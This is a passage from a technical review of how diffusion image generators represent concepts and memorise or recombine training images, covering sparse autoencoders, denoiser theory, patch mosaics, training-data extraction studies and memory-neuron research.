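To find a smile direction, a researcher has to look for smiles, whereas sparse autoencoders find features without anyone choosing the concepts in advance. They are harder to use on diffusion models, because the activations change from step to step as well as from layer to layer. Surkov and colleagues (2025) trained a separate autoencoder for each of several blocks of layers in SDXL-Turbo, a one-step generator, while Cywiński and Deja (2025) used one autoencoder for all the steps of a single block.

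Lei and Yao (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one dictionary of 10,240 directions on four blocks and all 50 steps of SDXL, a larger relative of Stable Diffusion. The dictionary explained about 60% of the variance, compared with 51% for separate dictionaries on SDXL-Turbo. They found the directions for a concept by running pairs of prompts that differed only in that concept and choosing the ten directions whose activity differed most.

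They then repeated the search under changed conditions and measured the overlap between the two sets of ten. If the sets share $s$ directions, the overlap is

$$J = \frac{s}{20-s}$$

| What changed between searches | Overlap, shared dictionary | Directions in common, out of ten | Overlap, separate dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompts | 0.811 | about 9 | 0.803 |
| The random seed | 0.525 | about 7 | 0.737 |
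| The range of denoising steps | 0.735 | about 8 | not applicable |

These are averages over eight concepts. About three in ten directions changed with the seed, but two random sets of ten would almost never share a direction, so the concepts have fairly stable directions. The activity also moved from the earliest block towards the middle and later ones as the noise disappeared.

The common dictionary is weaker evidence that the blocks represent concepts in the same way, because some of the consistency comes from the autoencoder's training rather than the generator. Lei and Yao gave each block its own adapter, corrected for the denoising step, and rewarded similar average codes in different blocks.

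On 142 prompts, subtracting the directions for nudity reduced the number of pictures in which a detector found exposed body parts from 59 to one. The best of five other methods left 16 such pictures. Lei and Yao also removed objects and styles, and found that styles were spread over many directions.

In *SAEmnesia*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) found that object concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.5 were spread out in the same way, so removing one could require changing several directions. They added labels to the autoencoder's training so that each concept would have a single direction. Reversing the direction for bears removed bears from pictures while preserving the pictures' style. On a benchmark of 20 objects, the method improved on Cywiński and Deja's by 9.22%. The labels produced the one-to-one match between concepts and directions, so it doesn't show how the generator would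 divide up concepts by itself. But the generator's weights didn't change, so its activations must already have had something in common across pictures of bears, which is similar to what a successful probe shows.

Both papers focus on removing concepts. An edit that makes a bear vanish may have cancelled "bear" or disrupted whatever the network was about to produce at that spot. A stricter test, like the one with doors, would be to add a bear to a scene that had none and check whether its pose and lighting fit.

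### Shared concepts in generators that also copy

Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the concepts in real photographs with those in pictures generated from the same captions. Their 32,000 directions came from the encoder DINOv2, not from the generators, so the results concern the output. If $\xi_k$ is the activation of direction $k$, the score is

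$$\delta(k) = \sigma\big(\mathbb{E}[\xi_k(\text{generated})] - \mathbb{E}[\xi_k(\text{real})]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and 0.5 means that a concept is equally strong in both sets. Across four generators, including two versions of Stable Diffusion, they found concepts that scored below 0.1, such as bird feeders and DVDs, and others above 0.9, such as palm trees and wooden backgrounds.

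In the same generators, Bohacek and colleagues also found pictures that reproduced highly specific templates from the training data. Successful edits don't rule out such copying. If a church generator reproduced a training photograph with a tree in it, switching off the tree units could still remove the tree. The edit would show that the generator uses those units in many pictures, but the unedited picture would still be a copy.

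## Copying and recombination in diffusion models

Some diffusion models represent concepts such as smiles and bears as directions in their activations that can be reused across images, and they also reproduce training photographs. A network that minimised its training objective perfectly could generate only its training images. Since most generated images are new, real networks must fall short of that minimum in a way that still produces coherent images.

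### Why a perfect denoiser can only copy

During training, a program takes an image $x_i$, adds random noise $\epsilon$ of strength $\sigma$ to get $y = x_i + \sigma\epsilon$, and gives $y$ to the network $f$. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the squared distance between $f(y)$ and $x_i$. (Many networks predict the noise instead, which amounts to the same thing, because subtracting the noise from $y$ leaves the image.)

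The same noisy picture could have come from any training image. If $p_i(y)$ is the probability that it came from image $i$, an answer $c$ has the average squared error

$$\sum_i p_i(y)\,\lVert c-x_i\rVert^2$$

Its derivative with respect to $c$ is $2\sum_i p_i(y)(c-x_i)$, which is zero when $c=\sum_i p_i(y)\,x_i$. The best answer is therefore an average of the training images, weighted by how likely each one is. For Gaussian noise and equally frequent images, this gives what Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, call the empirical denoiser:

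$$f_{\text{emp}}(y)=\frac{\sum_i e^{-\lVert y-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}\;x_i}{\sum_i e^{-\lVert y-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

To generate a picture, the program starts from noise and repeatedly moves part of the way towards the denoiser's estimate. A step from noise level $\sigma$ down to $\sigma'$ is

$$x_{\text{next}} = f(x)+\frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}\,\big(x-f(x)\big)$$

As $\sigma$ shrinks, the nearest training image outweighs all the others, and the last step, with $\sigma'=0$, outputs the estimate. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which the weight of a training image grows as the picture gets closer to it, so the next step pulls the picture more strongly towards that image.

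Two training images of two pixels each are enough to show this. One is white, $(1,1)$, and the other is black, $(-1,-1)$. The formula then reduces to giving both pixels the value $\tanh\big((y_1+y_2)/\sigma^2\big)$. Suppose that the starting noise makes the left pixel bright and the right one dark:

| Noise level | Current picture | Weight of the white image | Denoiser's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
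| 2 | (2.00, −1.20) | 0.60 | (0.20, 0.20) |
| 1 | (1.10, −0.50) | 0.77 | (0.54, 0.54) |
| 0.5 | (0.82, 0.02) | 0.999 | (1.00, 1.00) |
| 0.25 | (0.91, 0.51) | 1.000 | (1.00, 1.00) |
| 0 | (1.00, 1.00) | | |

The right pixel started dark and ended white, because one set of weights applies to the whole picture. No starting noise could lead to a picture with one white pixel and one black one.

A classifier can fit every training label and still do well on new images. Marion and Wu (2026) stress in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that diffusion models are different, because one that has fully memorised its training set generates only copies.

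### Training images extracted from generators

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, searched for copies of training images in the output of Stable Diffusion, which has 890 million weights and was trained on 160 million images. They took the captions of the 350,000 images with the most near-duplicates in the training set and generated 500 pictures from each caption, 175 million in total. Different starting noise normally leads to different pictures, so they suspected copying when at least ten of a caption's pictures were nearly identical. They then compared those pictures with the training images.

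The model had copied 94 training images by a strict measure of pixel distance. Inspection by eye raised the total to 109, or about one for every 3,200 captions. More than half were photographs of a recognisable person. Most of the copied images appeared at least 100 times in the training set. The search targeted duplicates, so it can't measure how often the model copies images that appear only once.

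Diffusion models can copy a training image that appears only once. Imagen, a Google model with 2 billion weights, copied 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated training images and three of the 500 most unusual ones, each of which appeared only once. The same search over 10,000 unusual images found no copies in Stable Diffusion. Nasr and colleagues attribute the difference to Imagen's larger size, longer training and smaller training set.

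They also trained 16 small diffusion models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and generated about a million images. These included copies of 1,280 training images, about 2.5% of the dataset. Separately, they used a network's error in removing noise from an image to decide whether the image had been in its training set. This identified 71% of the training images while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. The networks therefore responded differently to most of their training images than to new ones, even though they reproduced few of the training images.

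Later generators were trained on datasets with fewer duplicates, which reduced copying but did not end it. In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) found a set of training images that Stable Diffusion 2.0 still clearly reproduced.

Diffusion models can produce a recognisable picture of a person without copying a training image. When prompted for a photograph of Barack Obama, Stable Diffusion generated one that was clearly him but was far from every training image in pixel distance. The network must have learned something about his face that holds across photographs, similar to the CLIP units that respond to individual people.

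### Separate training sets, nearly the same pictures

The clearest behavioural evidence against copying comes from comparing networks that share no training images. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues (2023) trained two networks on non-overlapping sets of images from the same collection and started both from the same noise. When the training sets were small, each network reproduced images from its own set, but when the sets were large enough, both networks generated nearly the same image, which was not a copy from either set.

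Empirical denoisers for the two sets could not have produced such similar outputs, because each could only end at an image from its own set. The experiment also goes further than a leave-one-out test because it replaced every training image. The output barely changed, so it can't have depended much on any one of them. Similarly, the linear model in the section on theory learned the same edge detector from two sets of two-pixel pictures.

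This describes typical pictures, but a network could match its counterpart's output for nearly all starting noise and still copy a few heavily duplicated photographs. Near-duplicates in both parts of the collection could also explain some of the agreement.

### Pictures assembled from patches

Kamb and Ganguli attribute diffusion models' new images to two limits built into convolutional networks, locality and equivariance. Locality means that the network estimates each pixel from a limited window around it. Equivariance means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, because a convolutional layer applies the same weights everywhere.

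They worked out the best possible denoiser under these limits. Let $y_{\Omega(p)}$ be the part of the noisy picture in the window around pixel $p$, and let $q$ run over every patch of that size in every training image. If $q_0$ is the colour at the centre of the patch, the estimate for pixel $p$ is

$$f(y)_p=\frac{\sum_q e^{-\lVert y_{\Omega(p)}-q\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}\;q_0}{\sum_q e^{-\lVert y_{\Omega(p)}-q\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

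This is the empirical denoiser with patches in place of whole images. Each pixel now has its own set of weights, so distant parts of a picture can come from different training images. In the two-pixel example, a one-pixel window would turn the bright left pixel white and the dark right pixel black, producing a picture that was not in the training set.

When a diffusion model is both local and equivariant, it can place a patch from any position in a training image anywhere in a new image. Kamb and Ganguli call the result a patch mosaic. Equivariance alone would allow only shifted copies of whole training images, while locality alone would allow new combinations but keep each patch in its original position. They prove that if the generation process settles, each pixel takes the colour at the centre of the training patch that most resembles the pixel's surroundings. With one all-white and one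 all-black training image and patches of three by three pixels, this allows any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel matches the majority colour in the patch around it. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the image.

Real networks differ from this scheme in two ways that the theory must account for. Most add a border of zeros around the picture, so their output near the edge can depend on position. Measurements on trained networks also showed that the window starts large and shrinks to less than about five pixels across near the end. Kamb and Ganguli set the window size at each step to match the network, but took everything else in their formula from the training images.

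They then gave the formula and the trained network the same starting noise and compared the finished pictures pixel by pixel. The measure was $r^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match. Their summary gives medians of 0.94 to 0.96 for the best network on each of four datasets: MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and CelebA (faces of celebrities). Their detailed results for two network designs are somewhat lower in places:

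| Dataset | ResNet | U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CelebA | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The version in which patches keep their original positions was a better fit for the U-Net on CelebA. CelebA faces are aligned, so eyes and mouths nearly always appear in the same places. The U-Net's window can also cover the whole picture.

The theory also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs and shirts with three arms. When the window is only a few pixels wide, the pixels generated for one leg don't depend on how many other legs there are.

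Most large generators also have attention layers, which pass information between distant parts of a picture, and this breaks the assumption of locality. For a CIFAR-10 network with attention, the median $r^2$ fell to 0.77 on 100 pictures. The network often seemed to turn the theory's incoherent mosaic into a recognisable object on a smoother background. The empirical denoiser for whole images scored 0.48 on the same pictures, which is high for a formula that can only copy. Part of any score must therefore come from broad similarities, such as a bright sky above dark ground, so the gap between the two scores is more informative than either score alone.

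### Patches as features or as memories

A patch mosaic uses pieces of training images, but this doesn't settle whether the pieces recur in many photographs or come from just one. The weights in the formula suggest a way to measure this. Let $W_i$ be the total weight of all the patches from training image $i$, after merging near-duplicates. The effective number of images behind a pixel is then

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i W_i^2}$$

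If 500 photographs contribute equally, the result is 500. If one photograph has all the weight, it is 1.

In early steps, heavy noise spreads the weight over many images. In the last steps, each pixel follows the single closest patch, but these patches are only a few pixels wide and mostly show plain colours or simple edges, so many images contain nearly the same ones. The model is most likely to copy a fragment of one photograph in the middle steps, when the window is still large enough to contain something distinctive and the noise is low enough for one patch to outweigh the rest.

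The split-dataset result suggests that most of the pieces are shared. If networks with separate training sets assemble nearly the same picture, both sets must contain equivalent pieces. However, Kadkhodaie and colleagues did not trace pictures to patches, so this inference combines two findings from different networks.

Text-to-image models sometimes copy much larger pieces. *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied pictures in which only one region reproduces a training image. In the last denoising step, attention to the prompt's final token was far stronger in the copied region than in the rest of the picture, which let the researchers locate the copy. Such a region is a per-example memory if it comes from one photograph, even when the picture as a whole is new. Methods that compare whole images are worse at detecting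 these cases.

The match between theory and output also doesn't show that a network stores a collection of patches. Kamb and Ganguli's formula, like Domingos's, needs the training set to calculate a picture, whereas the network has only its weights.

### Weights that store faces and weights that summarise them

To find out what the weights contain, Zhang and colleagues analysed a denoiser small enough for exact results. It has one hidden layer:

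$$f(x)=W_2\,\max(0,\;W_1^{\top}x)$$

Each column of $W_1$ holds the incoming weights of one hidden unit, and the same column of $W_2$ holds what that unit adds to the output. The theorem describes a solution at which small changes to the weights can't reduce the training error. The form of this solution depends on the number of training images.

When the network has at least as many hidden units as training images, and training puts no penalty on large weights, the solution is approximately

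$$W_1=W_2=(r_1x_1,\;\dots,\;r_nx_n,\;0,\dots,0),\qquad r_i=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lVert x_i\rVert^2+\sigma^2}}$$

Each of the first $n$ units has a training image as its weights. If image $x_i$ enters the network, unit $i$ fires and the others stay at zero, because the theorem assumes that different images have negative dot products. The output is

$$\frac{\lVert x_i\rVert^2}{\lVert x_i\rVert^2+\sigma^2}\;x_i$$

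For an image of length 1 and noise of 0.2, that is 0.96 times the original. Each unit stores one image, unlike in the toy models that packed many examples into two units.

When there are many more images than units and the images fall into well-separated clusters, each cluster instead gets a block of units whose weights capture the main ways its images vary. Several units then fire for each image, and every unit responds to many images in its cluster. The same calculation helps explain why networks with separate training sets agree, since large samples from one source have nearly the same average and main patterns of variation.

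The theorem proves that these solutions exist, but not that training must reach them. Its assumption about dot products is restrictive because only a limited number of images can all have negative dot products with one another. Zhang and colleagues report that similar conclusions hold more generally, and they tested the prediction by training the network on CelebA faces. The learned columns of $W_1$ were recognisable as the training faces when there were five of them, but showed general patterns of variation when there were 10,000.

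Duplicates in the training data lead a network to store some single images while learning shared features from others. If some images appear many times while other clusters contain many different images, one solution uses one unit for each duplicated image and blocks of general units for the rest. A trained network developed both kinds of unit. This fits the evidence from Stable Diffusion, which copied heavily duplicated photographs and otherwise generated mostly new pictures.

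### Concentrated and spread-out activations

A stored image activates one unit strongly, while an image built from general patterns activates several units moderately. Zhang and colleagues measure this difference with the standard deviation of the activations within a layer. For example, if one of ten units has an activation of 1 and the others are at 0, the standard deviation is 0.3. If all ten are at 0.32, the activation vector has about the same length, but the standard deviation is zero.

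This measure was tested on three large diffusion models. Each test used pictures already identified as copies and an equal number identified as new, with activations read at a low noise level. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen copy scores higher than a randomly chosen new picture, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Model and training images | Copies and new pictures tested | AUC | Copies detected at 1% false alarms | Best earlier method, same measure |
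|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, LAION | 500 and 500 | 0.987 | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| DiT, ImageNet | 500 and 500 | 0.995 | 91.2% | 52.8% |
| EDM, CIFAR-10 | 100 and 100 | 0.998 | 98.4% | 1.3% |

The earlier method that did equally well on Stable Diffusion needs the prompt, whereas this one doesn't.

These figures are a correlation measured on selected samples. Half of the test pictures were copies, but copies are far rarer in ordinary use. If 100,000 pictures included 100 copies, the method would flag about 96 of the copies and about 999 new pictures, so more than nine in ten flagged pictures would be new. The tests also left out borderline cases, such as pictures with one copied region.

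A concentrated response also does not show that the most active unit stores the picture. The unit might detect a rare feature, as with high UnitMem scores, or respond to a caption that always leads to the same picture.

Zhang and colleagues also edited whole layers by adding the average activations for a style or concept, similar to how other researchers have used directions to make faces smile. In their examples, new pictures changed gradually as the edit got stronger, while copied pictures changed little at first and then abruptly. This suggests that the two kinds of picture depend on different internal states, though the comparison rests on examples, not a measured rate.

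### The search for memory neurons

In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) tried to locate the neurons responsible for individual copied pictures. They used 500 captions that cause Stable Diffusion 1.4 to copy training images. Some captions led to an exact copy, and others to a template, where the composition stayed the same but certain details varied. They searched the layers through which the prompt influences the picture.

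For each caption, the method selected neurons that were unusually active compared with ordinary captions. It switched them all off, then switched them back on one at a time, and kept off only those that caused signs of copying to reappear. This left a median of four neurons for exact copies and 21 for templates. For 28 of the exact copies, switching off a single neuron was enough.

A separate network that detects copied images scored the similarity between the generated and training images. For exact copies, switching off the selected neurons lowered the median score from 0.83 to 0.09. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers lowered it only to 0.80. Switching off up to 750 of the selected neurons had little effect on the quality of images generated from ordinary captions.

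These neurons affect copying, but several are not memories of single images. Two of them accounted for 17% of the exact copies. One was associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers, so each was involved in copying many images. Hintersdorf and colleagues also note that the neurons trigger the copying, while other parts of the network carry it out. Removing the neurons could therefore break the link between a caption and a picture without erasing the picture from the network.

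Kowalczuk and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2024 study, found that this is what happens. They switched off the selected neurons and then searched for other inputs, in place of the original caption, that would still lead to the training image. They did the same for a second method, which removes single weights. The table gives the share of images that the model could still copy:

| Model | What the researchers removed | With the original captions | With inputs found by searching |
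|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Selected neurons | 20% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Selected weights | 0% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Selected neurons | 6% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Selected weights | 0% | 53% |

A long enough search could make a generator produce almost any picture, including one it had never memorised. The researchers therefore ran the same short search on images that the model did not copy. The search succeeded for at most 2% of them, so the recovered pictures must have come mainly from the network's weights.

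Many different inputs led to the same copied image. In the layers that the two removal methods target, the activations for these inputs differed about as much as those for captions of different images, or only slightly less. The neurons and weights that the methods selected also changed from one input to the next. Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that memories in these models are not local. Retraining all the weights worked much better, leaving 2% of the images recoverable in version 1.4 and 6% in version 2.0, without lowering picture quality.

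Some of the variation between activations is unsurprising because it occurs in layers that process the text input, which the researchers had changed. But the activations also varied in the network's other layers.

This result seems to conflict with the concentrated activations that Zhang and colleagues found. But Kowalczuk and colleagues compared activations in the first denoising step, when the picture is almost pure noise, while Zhang and colleagues used pictures with little noise left. Different inputs could produce different activations at first and the same concentrated activations by the end. Nobody has tested this by tracking the activations for one copied image through all the steps.

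Kowalczuk and colleagues also tried two methods designed to remove whole concepts, such as a style or a type of object. The search still recovered 97% of the copied images after one method and 98% after the other. Suppressing a concept is evidently different from erasing a photograph, but both methods worked from a single caption or variations of it, which may be why they failed.

### Copying where training images are sparse

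Since one network can produce both copies and new pictures, it helps to know which images it is likely to copy. Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, argue that this depends on how many other training images lie nearby. Let $p$ be the probability that a random image falls within a certain distance of a given point. With $P$ independent training images, the chance that none of them does is

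$$(1-p)^P\approx e^{-pP}$$

With 10,000 images and $p=1/1{,}000$, there are likely to be about ten neighbours, and the network can learn what they have in common. If $p$ is one in a million, there is a 99% chance of having no neighbour. The empirical denoiser then has no other image to blend with a training image in that region.

Merger and Goldt trained diffusion models on subsets of CIFAR-10 and measured each training image's average squared distance to its ten nearest neighbours. Images in sparse regions, where this distance is large, had more copies among the generated pictures. When the researchers replaced the generated pictures with held-out photographs, the pattern almost disappeared, so the spacing of the images alone doesn't explain it. With larger training sets, copying declined overall and lasted longest in the sparse regions. Lorries and cars, which vary more in CIFAR-10 than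 aeroplanes and ships, were also copied more.

The theory predicts a sharp boundary between copying and producing new pictures, but the experiments showed a gradual change. It also uses pixel distance, while a network may treat two images as close because they share a feature. A photograph that appears 500 times in the training data has 500 near neighbours, yet generators copy such photographs most readily. This fits the theory only if near copies count as a single image.

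During this gradual change, networks also generate pictures that are neither copies nor entirely new. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) compares each generated picture with the training images and with the network's other output. Some pictures match no training image but appear repeatedly. Pham calls these spurious, a term for false memories in older models of associative memory. As the training set grows, they become more common while copying declines, then disappear as the network comes to generate mostly new pictures. Networks with more units need more training images to make this transition. A spurious picture could be a blend of a few similar images, like the clusters in the toy model that had too many examples to store separately.

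### Traces of training images without copies

A network can treat its training images differently without reproducing any of them. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, call this structural memorisation. They added the same amount of noise to training images and held-out images, measured the network's average error in recovering each group, and calculated

$$G(\sigma)=\frac{L_{\text{held-out}}(\sigma)-L_{\text{training}}(\sigma)}{L_{\text{training}}(\sigma)}$$

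An error of 0.012 on held-out images and 0.010 on training images would give a gap of 0.2. In networks trained on ImageNet and CIFAR, the gap grew with longer training, larger networks and smaller training sets. It also grew when the researchers divided CIFAR-10 into more classes and gave the network each image's class label, because each class then had fewer images.

The gap between training and held-out images was largest at intermediate noise levels. With heavy noise, the best estimate is close to the average of all images, so it fits both sets about equally well. With very little noise, an imperfect network returns its input nearly unchanged, which also works equally well for both. At intermediate levels, the empirical denoiser pulls the estimate towards particular training images, so a network that partly approximates it does better on those images.

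Kaiser and Kollmann also studied pictures partway through generation. They used the encoder DINOv2 to compare the network's estimate of the final picture with the 20 nearest training images and the 20 nearest held-out images of the same class. The estimates were closer to the training images, and the difference grew with training. Similarity to the held-out images did not fall, so the pictures were not becoming less realistic.

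These measurements are averages, so they can't show whether a network stores a separate trace of each image or fits the peculiarities of the training set as a whole. The comparison during generation also depends on how DINOv2 measures similarity. Even so, the results show that a lack of copies in a generator's output isn't enough to conclude that it has memorised nothing.

### What networks learn before they start to copy

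Marion and Wu argue that researchers have largely explained why large diffusion models rarely copy training images. Earlier studies found that the number of training steps before copying begins grows in proportion to the size of the training set, and training of large models ends long before that point. Marion and Wu confirmed the relationship on CIFAR-10 subsets of 2,048 to 16,384 images. If it held up to Stable Diffusion's 160 million images, copying would begin after about 78,000 times as many steps as with 2,048 images. A photograph with hundreds of duplicates appears in training hundreds of times as often as others, which may be why a model can copy it much earlier.

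In their view, the open question is what a network learns before it starts copying, which the balance between network size and data doesn't explain. Larger networks started copying sooner, but they also generated better pictures before they did. Smaller batches and larger training steps also improved the pictures, although existing theory describes their effects only at the end of training.

The usual measures of quality do little to detect copying, because they compare the overall distribution of generated pictures with that of real ones. Marion and Wu found that the distance between these distributions was almost the same for training images as for held-out images throughout training, even as the network went from generating new pictures to generating copies. In some runs, this distance fell, rose and fell again. They suspected that the network was learning broad structure and fine detail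 at different times, but the errors at separate noise levels showed no such pattern.

Marion and Wu treat the patch-mosaic theory as one of several partial explanations, alongside limited network size and the effects of the training method, and consider it unclear how these interact. The theory describes the best denoiser that locality and equivariance allow, so it doesn't account for how far training has progressed, while the results on training time don't describe the features a network has learned by a given step.
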